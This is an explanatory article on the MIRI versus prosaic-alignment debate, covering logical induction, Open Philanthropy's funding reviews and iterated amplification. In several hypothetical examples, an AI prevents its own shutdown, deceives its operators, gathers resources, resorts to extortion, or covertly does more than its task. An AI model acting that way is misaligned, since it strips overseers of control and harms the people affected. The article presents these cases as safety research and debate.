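# The debate between MIRI's agent foundations research and prosaic AI alignment

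## MIRI's research agenda and Christiano's 2016 case for aligning known methods

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what the people responsible for them want, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Much of the field is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across most intellectual work, and with whatever follows it. From about 2016, researchers who shared that concern disagreed publicly about what to study first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held that making AGI safe would probably require a much deeper theory of reasoning and decision-making than anyone had. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI for much of the period, held that researchers should start with existing machine learning methods and try to align the systems those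 methods might produce.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name in 2013. In 2014 MIRI published a technical report by Christiano on one of the central problems of its research programme.

### Why a capable system might do the wrong thing

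Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, liked to use the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* to explain the problem. In a talk at Google, which he wrote up for MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he imagined Mickey Mouse programming the broom to fill a cauldron. The program scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the broom picks whatever action gives the highest expected score. Mickey cares about other things, such as not flooding the workshop, but he left them out of the score. The goal also has no natural stopping point, although it looks modest. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, adding more water still raises the expected score a little, and so does preventing anyone from switching the broom off.

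Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because nobody designs the finished system. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that the computer follows. A person using machine learning instead writes a formula with many adjustable numbers, a measure of success, and a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly, over many examples, to improve the measure. This procedure is a search, and the trained system is whatever it finds. In reinforcement learning, which matters most below, the measure is a reward for the system's actions. Machine learning works where hand-written rules fail. For example, programmers never managed to write down what a cat looks like, but they can train a system to recognise one.

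A search can also satisfy its measure in a way nobody intended. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell types of insect apart on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate, but it had learned to go by the size of the air bubbles, which differed because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different insects on different days.

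### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI set out its programme in a 2014 report, which it renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divide the work into three parts: designing an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making the agent tolerate correction when its programmers have made mistakes. Most of the report is about the first part, highly reliable agent design.

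Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue for the value of theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on a supposed chess-playing machine and concluded that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that would lay out the tree of all possible continuations and reason backwards from the ends. No computer can search the whole tree, but every practical chess program approximates that search, and the ideal explains why the approximations work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of theory for general intelligence. They granted that engineers often build first and understand later, and that someone might reach superintelligence through poorly understood heuristics, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the result. They also thought testing would not be enough, because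 a system smarter than its testers will meet situations and find strategies that the tests never covered.

As a rule of thumb for finding suitable problems, Soares's talk suggests asking what would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. Chess would be solved, since a computer could search the whole game tree, but "put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects" would remain unsolved because nobody knows what program to run.

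Logical uncertainty is one example of the problems this research addressed. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary probability theory forbids this. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must then be as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the denial, so the claim gets probability 0. The theory therefore cannot describe a reasoner who knows the rules of arithmetic but has not worked out all their consequences. Every real reasoner is in that position, and an AI predicting what a piece of software will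 do is in it constantly.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. A slow theorem-prover runs in the background and settles which shares pay out. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time) makes unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited loss.

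The 10% answer follows from this rule. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader could sell a share for each digit, collect 20 cents, and pay out a dollar about once in ten sales, for an average gain of 10 cents per sale. By waiting for the theorem-prover to settle old bets before placing new ones, the trader could keep its exposure small while its winnings grew without limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so its prices for distant digits must approach 10 cents, unless there is some efficient way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the general argument that any efficiently detectable pattern missing from the prices is an opportunity for some trader, so the prices must come to reflect it.

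"Logical Induction" (2016) proved that a computable logical inductor exists. It also called its algorithm "ultimately impractical", because the algorithm wastes resources and gains its good properties only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that takes. The result was an advance of the kind Shannon made, describing what good reasoning would be and leaving the engineering for later.

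The other problems in highly reliable agent design have a similar character.

- Realistic world-models. The standard mathematical account of learning, Ray Solomonoff's from 1964, puts the learner outside the world it observes. A real AI is part of the world it has to model. It must also keep hold of its goals when that model changes: a system told to make diamonds, with "diamond" defined by arrangements of atoms, needs to find diamonds again in a model built on quantum physics.
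- Decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. An agent that plays an exact copy of itself, and treats the copy's choice as fixed, will defect. But the copy is bound to choose the same way, so cooperating would have paid more. Nobody had a satisfactory general account of what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something it does not in fact do, or of what to assume about a near-copy that agrees 98% of the time.
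- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An AI that builds a smarter successor cannot check the successor's every move in advance, or the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent formal system of enough power cannot prove its own consistency, let alone vouch for another system that reasons the same way.

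Research on error tolerance included corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its overseers stay in charge. One proposed method adds a bonus to the system's score when it is switched off, set so that the system expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The system then gains nothing by pressing the button or by preventing anyone from pressing it. Soares objects that the system also gains nothing by keeping the button working. It behaves as though the chance of a press were zero, and would accept an update that deleted the button from its code.

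MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* rates the organization's own progress in 2015 and 2016 on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Logical uncertainty, grouped with part of the world-model problem, scores 5 in both years. Error tolerance scores 1 in both years, and goal specification rises from 1 to 2. By MIRI's own impressions, the work had gone best where it was closest to pure mathematics and worst on the questions most people would first associate with "alignment".

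### MIRI's second agenda

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time for at least the next year studying the case in which techniques like those of present-day machine learning produce AGI (MIRI 2016). The paper by Taylor and colleagues followed that summer and set out eight research topics. One, informed oversight, is the problem of training a system to produce, along with each action, a report that helps a human judge it. A system that writes stories for a human's approval might plagiarise, because copying is easier to do than to detect. Another, mild optimisation, is the problem of designing a system that stops once it has done the job well enough.

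Christiano influenced this agenda considerably. MIRI's announcement thanked him and Yudkowsky for many of the initial ideas, and "informed oversight" was his term. The agenda also adopted a requirement he pressed throughout the debate, that an aligned system should be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as the unaligned systems others could build. When Taylor presented the work in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she assumed that AGI would resemble existing systems and might arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident of either assumption but thought them plausible enough to plan for.

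MIRI soon cut back its work on the agenda. Its *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute had found the agenda "less obviously tractable" than its other lines of research, and that the researchers on it had moved to other projects. Over the same period, MIRI's staff came to expect AGI sooner and to think it more likely to resemble machine learning. In 2017 they also held a workshop on Christiano's research agenda. So the two sides disagreed less about what AGI would look like than about whether anyone could align such a system without first understanding intelligence far better.

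### Christiano's argument

Christiano set out his case on 19 November 2016 in the essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. By "prosaic AGI" he meant AGI that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would scale up known methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, with more computing power and a good deal of tinkering. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning such a system.

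Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think. In the rest of the essay, he argues that even a 10% chance should dominate the field's priorities.

To show what could go wrong, Christiano imagined a decentralised autonomous organisation, a business that software runs by itself, in which reinforcement learning maximises profit. Such a business might make cheaper goods than any human firm, and might also outdo human firms at lobbying governments and at extortion. While it is weak, its shareholders can collect the profits and the law can restrain it. Both become impossible as the underlying AI improves, and the shareholders have no way to make the business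 pursue what they actually want. Profit is easy to calculate and train on, but nobody knew how to train on "what the shareholders would approve of if they understood everything".

The alignment researcher Alex Turner later objected to this way of describing reinforcement learning. He argued that rewards adjust a system during training, but the resulting system need not care about reward at all, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that cares about human wishes. Christiano accepted the premise but replied that there is still a huge gap between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects on a system's goals and having a method for giving it the goals one has chosen. The exchange weakens the picture of a machine that single-mindedly pursues reward, but researchers still lack such a method.

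Christiano thought restraint might well work for a while, with developers using only systems weak enough to control. But anyone who cheated would gain an economic advantage, and if the technology were powerful enough, a few cheaters could overtake an honest majority. He thought humanity would probably cope, but that there was a significant and unacceptable risk it would not.

Why not wait until AGI is closer and easier to study? His answer rests on the definition. Prosaic AGI involves no new ideas, so building it will not supply the idea that alignment lacks. Researchers would learn details, such as which network architecture works best, and could run experiments on the real thing. That might make them several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing. The existing proposals for alignment were research projects that nobody could yet turn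 into code, and they did not depend much on such details. (His own proposal, iterated amplification, was at the same early stage.)

Christiano bounded the benefit of knowing AGI's design in advance for the worst case, in which every possible design needs its own completely different method of alignment. Knowing the design speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is 1/4, a researcher who works on the most likely design now has one chance in four of doing useful work, so each hour is worth, on average, a quarter of an hour by someone who already knows the design. Waiting to learn the design therefore makes each hour of work at most four times as productive.

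The bound holds only on average, and only for the first hours of effort, before returns diminish. In three cases out of four, the researcher in the example wastes all of the work, as Christiano acknowledged when a reader questioned the formula. To guard against this, a field has to work on several designs, which requires more effort in total. The bound also assumes that researchers can list the candidates and already have the concepts they need to work on each. If a needed concept is missing, as MIRI believed, researchers cannot list the candidates or assign them probabilities.

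Christiano also argued for starting early because, if prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment research is worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years as it is if AGI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If the probability of AGI within 15 years is only 20%, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case deserves about 70% of the attention. If research is worth only twice as much in the early case, that share falls to a third. Much of the urgency therefore depends on the tenfold figure, which Christiano offered as a simple heuristic. He added that AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it arrived early, because there would be less time for new ideas to emerge, and that work on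 prosaic systems would probably carry over to other kinds, which would use many of the same techniques.

### Is prosaic alignment possible?

Christiano reported that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning AI built with known methods was probably hopeless. If so, the other arguments for working on it matter little. He gave two replies.

One of Christiano's arguments was that nobody should be confident that prosaic alignment is impossible. Such a claim covers every possible solution, including those no one has thought of, so it is very hard to get right. He compared it to saying that a computer system cannot be broken into. He thought the arguments against prosaic alignment were nowhere near rigorous enough to justify that confidence.

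This argument works against anyone who claims a proof of impossibility, but less well against the view he was answering, that prosaic alignment is *probably* infeasible in practice. A person can hold that view without surveying every possible solution, by judging that no one is likely to find one in time. The comparison with computer security also applies to anyone who declares an AGI safe, since that is a universal claim too, that no situation and no strategy will bring out dangerous behaviour. Taylor and colleagues had set themselves such a standard, a system that after some period "makes zero significant mistakes". If universal claims are hard to establish, a successful alignment method will be hard to recognise.

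Christiano gave a more positive reason for hope in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. In his view, many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which inclined him to think that AI safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. This is weak evidence about alignment, because the problems with that record mostly have precise statements and alignment did not have one. A hundred years is also much longer than his own forecast of 10 to 20 years.

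Christiano's second reply was that an impossibility result would also be useful. If prosaic AGI cannot be aligned, developers cannot build it first and make it safe later, and only coordination between them would prevent a catastrophe. Strong evidence that it cannot be aligned could persuade AI researchers to change course, which he thought they were unlikely to consider otherwise.

That holds if researchers can explain why they failed. They can also run out of time, leaving partly working methods and no agreement on whether the next one would have succeeded. Developers with money at stake could take that as a reason to carry on. Christiano's reply shows that it is worth trying hard to align prosaic AGI, and worth trying to prove that it cannot be done, but not that this effort should take the largest share of the field's time, as he recommended. Someone who thinks that a solution exists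 but is unlikely to be found within twenty years can accept both replies and still put most of the money into theory, provided theory has better odds, which the essay does not estimate.

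## The dispute from 2017 over whether agent foundations research would help

Whether theory had better odds depended on judgements about how intelligence works and what sort of problem alignment is. In January 2017 Jessica Taylor, one of the MIRI researchers working on machine learning, tried to list those judgements for both sides. She compared Christiano's view with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, which she thought similar enough to treat as one. Soares confirmed that her list resembled some of his main reasons.

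### What divided the two sides

Both sides agreed about the danger. They held that an AI can be highly intelligent and still have a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. They expected a very capable AI to gather resources and deceive its operators by default, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They also thought that most sensible-looking objectives go wrong when maximized, as the broom's did, and that patching one such failure usually leads to another.

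MIRI's researchers were confident that subjects which look messy often have simple, undiscovered principles behind them. Taylor's example was minimax, the rule Shannon's ideal chess player follows, which someone could in principle have discovered by noticing how people plan in games. If a system approximates a rule like that, its designers can explain why it acts as it does. A neural network trained to predict mathematical results must handle logical uncertainty somehow, but its method stays hidden and researchers learn little from it. On this view, designers who cannot explain their system's reasoning have no good grounds for calling it aligned.

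Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology, where evolution is a simple large-scale principle that explains little about how a particular organism works. As in his 2016 essay, he pointed out that learning algorithms had done better than systems built on a theory of how to think. He also doubted that MIRI was working on the parts of the problem that mattered. People get by without a finished decision theory, so an AI that helps them with what they want day to day might not need one either. MIRI suspected that the same confusions would return once anyone tried to define "what they want" precisely.

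Christiano's view that technical problems tend to be either solvable or provably impossible also shaped how he worked. He expected that if a problem was impossible, there would be a reason one could state. For example, a learning algorithm can have good statistical guarantees on new cases that resemble its training examples, but not on cases that are recognisably different, because two models can agree on every training example and disagree about everything else. He would therefore propose a solution, look for the reason it fails, and repeat. This process should end in either a working method or a clear reason why the problem can't be solved.

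Taylor saw the two sides converging on the view that an aligned agent needs its own way to acquire certain simple rules of reasoning. These rules work even where feedback is slow or absent, as when astronomers draw conclusions about distant galaxies. A careless developer might find them by brute-force search and get an agent with unwanted goals, which an aligned agent would have to compete with. Christiano mostly agreed, and favoured theoretical work on this problem, though not of MIRI's kind. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach overall. She thought that if it failed, it would probably be because finding one good design is far easier than finding a way to align whatever others build.

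### Wei Dai's objection and Christiano's recipe

Wei Dai, who had been commenting at length on Christiano's blog, thought both sides were too optimistic. Dai argued that an aligned system has to contain either a human controller or a complicated account of human values, so it takes more resources to design, maintain and secure than a paperclip maximiser. Dai also thought people might need many decades to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to let a machine work out human values. Dai softened this second objection as it applied to MIRI after being reminded that Yudkowsky now preferred to start with an AGI limited to particular tasks.

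Dai did not expect clear obstructions either. Dai argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so nobody will prove them impossible. They will instead take longer to build, for many messy reasons, and a proof that one approach fails would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

Christiano answered that he wanted a way to transform any AI into an aligned one, not just an aligned AI. When Dai said that no such universal transformation could exist with a fixed overhead, Christiano narrowed the claim to a single research programme, such as the search for better neural networks and training algorithms to run on ever more hardware. He wanted a recipe that uses the programme's own products to make an aligned system competitive with whatever the programme would otherwise have produced. The extra effort should ideally be "sublinear", meaning that it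 grows more slowly than the programme does. If the programme grows a hundredfold and the extra safety work only tenfold, the safety work needed per unit of ordinary work falls by a factor of ten.

This version makes failure informative, because researchers might show that no recipe exists for a particular programme, and Christiano expected that he could then convince people to treat that programme with care. He already had a candidate, a translation system that builds a model of how a human would rate translations, then searches for the output that the model rates highest. He thought this might prove an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal.

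Dai pointed out that having a recipe for programme A and another for programme B does not give you a recipe for a system that combines them, so you would have to treat all the world's research as a single programme. Christiano hoped to solve A, then B, then the combination, giving priority to the combinations developers seemed likely to use. He admitted that this was unlikely to work without "new abstractions". That was a large concession to MIRI, which had been saying all along that the necessary concepts were missing.

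### Open Philanthropy's reviews

The dispute also affected funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics to review five recent MIRI results. Four of the results were on logical uncertainty, and one was on how a system can reason about computations like its own. The academics did not see the work on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but, with one notable exception, unimpressive. Together the results looked like what an intelligent graduate student could produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

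MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' verdict is weak evidence of how much progress it had made. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view in July 2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for the research, but he settled for a simple one. It starts from the premises that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes,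 and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first.

Dewey agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he doubted that MIRI's work would produce a theory that applied to real systems. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered inspiration a much weaker kind of usefulness.

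He also noted that few AI researchers championed the work, although some had taken up other MIRI topics such as corrigibility. He considered whether MIRI's style and distance from academia might explain this, as he believed they explained why philosophers had neglected MIRI's decision theory, which he rated a very significant advance. But for the decision theory he could rely on a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, and he had no comparable endorsement from AI researchers.

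Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. This estimate assumed that the research would reach a high level of maturity and that relatively little other alignment research would be done. If people did a reasonable amount of that other research, his estimate fell to about 10%. His main alternative, which drew on Christiano's work, was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, so that a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people endorse.

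The drop from 20% to 10% means that Dewey expected other work to make mature theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would have helped. Both numbers assume that the research matures, so neither is the probability that MIRI would succeed. Someone who shared his 10% and gave the research a 50% chance of maturing would put the overall probability at 5%.

Dewey based his funding advice on the 10%, which was enough for him to want to support some of this work. Other funders were likely to neglect it, so a grant would make a difference if the research turned out to matter. MIRI could also use the money immediately. Its researchers had been among the first to argue that AI posed an existential risk, and he gave considerable weight to their being much more optimistic about the research than he was. But the research attracted few AI researchers to the field, and he expected most of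 the value of safety funding to come from attracting them. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its theory would apply, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

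### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's reconstruction decent but changed the step about minor mistakes. In his version, many mistakes that seem small early in the design make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them with the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the front. A carelessly written program can therefore run past the end of the memory set aside for the text, and attackers were still exploiting such errors decades later.

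The comparison shows how much trouble an early choice can cause later. But storing the length was an ordinary engineering option that required no deep theory, so the example supports taking care over early decisions more than it supports MIRI's particular research. Programmers have also been able to fix the resulting vulnerabilities as they found them, whereas MIRI's argument depends on the further premise that some AI failures will leave no opportunity for repair.

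Soares did not expect most failures to be catastrophic. He thought a safety-conscious team would most likely fail to build AGI at all, or would see plainly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. The aim of basic theory was to help with many kinds of failure at once. MIRI studied a problem as general as logical uncertainty because understanding how a system reasons should make it easier to direct. Soares did not have in mind a specific disaster that ignorance of logical uncertainty would cause.

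Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that one of the research topics would address. Soares listed several failures, including a system that misleads its programmers and one whose objective matches the intended goal only while the system is weak. But he said there was usually no simple link between a particular topic and a particular failure. This makes his case hard to test, because no single failure would count as the one the theory should have prevented. As historical evidence, he cited Shannon, Turing, Bayes and the causality researcher Judea Pearl, who had produced basic theory that people went on to use, and the continued usefulness of Bayesian justifications in machine learning. None of these theories is a complete description of a reasoning system, which is what Dewey had been looking for.

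### Had Christiano's approach had less scrutiny?

In the comments on Dewey's review, Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Dai also noted that all four advisers in the 2016 review had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach, so they might share a blind spot. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano had also tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work.

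Christiano accepted that more discussion would expose more problems in his approach. But he was already writing pseudocode and code, which made it easier to criticise, and he thought the problems found so far would also appear in MIRI's. A trained network can be unreliable in new situations, and so can Solomonoff's method or a logical inductor. His plan requires breaking a hard piece of thinking into steps that a person can carry out, while MIRI's requires steps that a computer can carry out, such as a single logical deduction. He had also published definitions of what people would want after careful reflection, and critics had attacked them. He thought MIRI's equivalent had escaped because it was too vague to attack. He concluded that researchers should work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or logical uncertainty. (In 2018 he would charge that agent foundations defers the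 hard problems.)

Dai disputed the parallel, arguing that a finished theory of agency might explain how to pursue an exactly specified goal, which is little use to a person who has no such goal and has to divide up a task. If Solomonoff's method is unreliable, Dai added, that is a reason to look for a better ideal, as MIRI was doing. Dai also thought MIRI's approach might draw the field away from opaque designs, whereas Christiano would always have to compete with developers willing to use any technique that worked. Dewey granted that the point about scrutiny had some merit, but still found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid and easier to understand.

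### Does intelligence have a simple theory?

Soares thought that good reasoning about the consequences of actions has a short description, and that people who knew it could build systems whose reasoning they could inspect. He did not think anyone needed to know this description to build a powerful AI, and wrote that he would have been less worried if he had thought so. He feared that a search would produce capable reasoning that nobody understood. The success of deep learning therefore does not refute his view, though it makes developers less likely to wait for a theory.

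Richard Ngo named the question "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. The term refers to the view that intelligence resembles momentum more than it resembles evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum with an exact equation. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write an equation for a given animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of realism at the time but later came to endorse something very close to it.

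The same argument came up again in the discussion of his retrospective *What just happened* (2026). One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Someone replied by asking whether anyone before Newton would have expected a law as simple as F = ma, or anyone before Darwin a theory as simple as evolution, but conceded that not every field has had such a success. People who do not understand a subject cannot easily tell whether it is messy or only looks that way. The examples therefore show that apparent mess is weak evidence against a simple theory of intelligence, but because they are all successes, they give little reason to think that one exists.

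### Four arguments for the research

By 2020 it was unclear what the two sides disagreed about. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (Issa Rice, 2020) separated three arguments for giving top priority to research on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) added a fourth, more modest one.

- Incidental utility. The research produces something useful for safety, such as a better understanding of failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This argument does not claim that the research should take priority over other work.
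- Deconfusion. Nobody can expect to align advanced AI while badly confused about reasoning and agency. Becoming less confused will help people foresee, detect and fix problems, even if no exact theory results.
- Precise specification. Researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, in a way that lets its designers understand how it reasons.
- Prediction. Researchers can find a theory that tells them roughly how any given agent will behave, including one that somebody else built with opaque machine learning.

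Only precise specification and prediction need a precise mathematical theory of rationality to exist. Prediction requires much more of that theory, which has to cover every agent rather than just one that can be built safely, as in precise specification. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, was working towards it. In the comments on Rice's post, Vanessa Kosoy called prediction too ambitious because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable.

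MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Abram Demski, for example, thought safety work seemed fairly hopeless while researchers were still so confused, though he did not believe in "a true rationality out there in the world". Soares's reply to Dewey also argued for deconfusion. Dewey's complaint about complete axiomatic descriptions counts mainly against precise specification and prediction, so it could be correct without refuting MIRI's main argument.

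Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to deconfusion itself. He thought imprecise theories can help with the things they directly describe but are unreliable as a foundation for anything further. A theory of ideal reasoning would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to inform the design of AGI, and he doubted that an imprecise theory would still be useful by the end. He made an exception for deconfusion about AGI itself. For example, he thought it was important to clear up the belief that people could always just unplug a dangerous system.

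## The 2018 exchanges over capability amplification and learned deference

Christiano had a specific proposal for aligning machine learning systems, iterated amplification, and in 2018 Yudkowsky argued at length that it would not work. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, another critique, condenses the proposal into a single recursion:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a human and A[n] is the current AI assistant. The first assistant, A[0], is a simple one. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human working with many copies of A[n]. Given a hard question, the human splits it into easier ones, hands them to the copies and assembles the answers. This team is slow and expensive but more capable than any of its members. Distillation trains a single, faster model, A[n+1], to give the answers the team would have given. The human then repeats the process with copies of A[n+1].

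Christiano explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the human does very little towards the end of training, when several copies of the current AI jointly act as the overseer. The safety argument is inductive. If the first assistant, A[0], is aligned, and neither amplification nor distillation introduces misalignment, every later assistant is aligned too.

Christiano modelled his amplification method on the Go program AlphaGo. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network then learns to suggest those directly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, which keeps the process aimed at winning. He argued that an amplified human has only human judgement in place of such a score, so the method can get no further than that judgement would with unlimited time. Christiano agreed, but thought that people, even working in short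 stretches, would eventually reach good enough answers.

### Aligned workers in an unaligned organisation

Yudkowsky wrote up his objections in March 2018 and published them in May, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He began with amplification, drawing on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky added that the person inside could not use the room to order the food they like, because they do not understand its answers. He pictured amplification as a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" of workers who each live for one day and pass messages to one another without any of them seeing the overall plan. The workers' good intentions would then have no influence on what the organisation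 does.

As a test case, he asked how a team whose members know arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough to someone who does not understand calculus. He thought the team could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood, and that program might have any goal. The one-day limit came from Christiano's own set-up, since nobody could collect enough training examples if each worker needed a month.

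Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because some process inside it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing one, and repeat. He conceded that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation together, so the plan depends on whether people can safely break hard thinking into small pieces. He proposed to test this by experiment, and expected good demonstrations within a year or two.

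In the comments, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week. A week is long enough to learn what others have found and add to it, but ten minutes is not, so the organisation would have to hold knowledge that no individual member had. Christiano thought this was possible, with different people keeping track of different constraints on a theory, and that anything people can state formally can be divided up.

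But if nobody holds the whole theory, nobody can tell whether it is dangerous just by looking at it. Christiano answered that a theory containing a hostile optimiser must contain thoughts about how to subvert the system, and that a team could divide the work of finding and understanding them. Another commenter objected that this only moves the alignment problem into the rules for combining the pieces, where it looks just as hard.

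### Imitating a human

Distillation raised a different difficulty. The proposal excited Yudkowsky because of the idea of copying a human exactly. A perfect imitation of a decent person is just as decent, whereas a system trained to win a person's approval may learn to manipulate them. Yudkowsky was willing to trust Christiano with enormous power, and therefore to trust a perfect copy of him too.

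He thought that making such a copy would be harder than building something smarter than the original. A program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier to build than one that imitates his style so well that a scholar cannot tell the difference. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate people perfectly would therefore already be superintelligent, and its builders would have to align it before they could use it for alignment.

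Loosening the standard of imitation makes the AI less powerful but weakens the guarantee. Yudkowsky would have accepted a copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent and known to be otherwise identical. A copy that only passes for human under questioning could still have any harmful property that the questioner can't detect.

Christiano agreed with nearly all of this and said he was not counting on exact imitation. He hoped to train imperfect imitations that make many mistakes but do no harmful optimisation, so that a less competent copy would still be safe. This gives up the feature Yudkowsky had found most attractive, because once the copy can differ from the person, its safety depends on some way of ruling out harmful differences.

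### X and only X

Ruling them out is hard because training usually tests whether a system does its task, not whether it also does something else. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and check that it solves them, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. It is easy to write a training objective for solving the cube, but not for solving the cube and doing nothing else. A careless team can therefore start training at once, while a careful team must first solve new basic problems. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a project.

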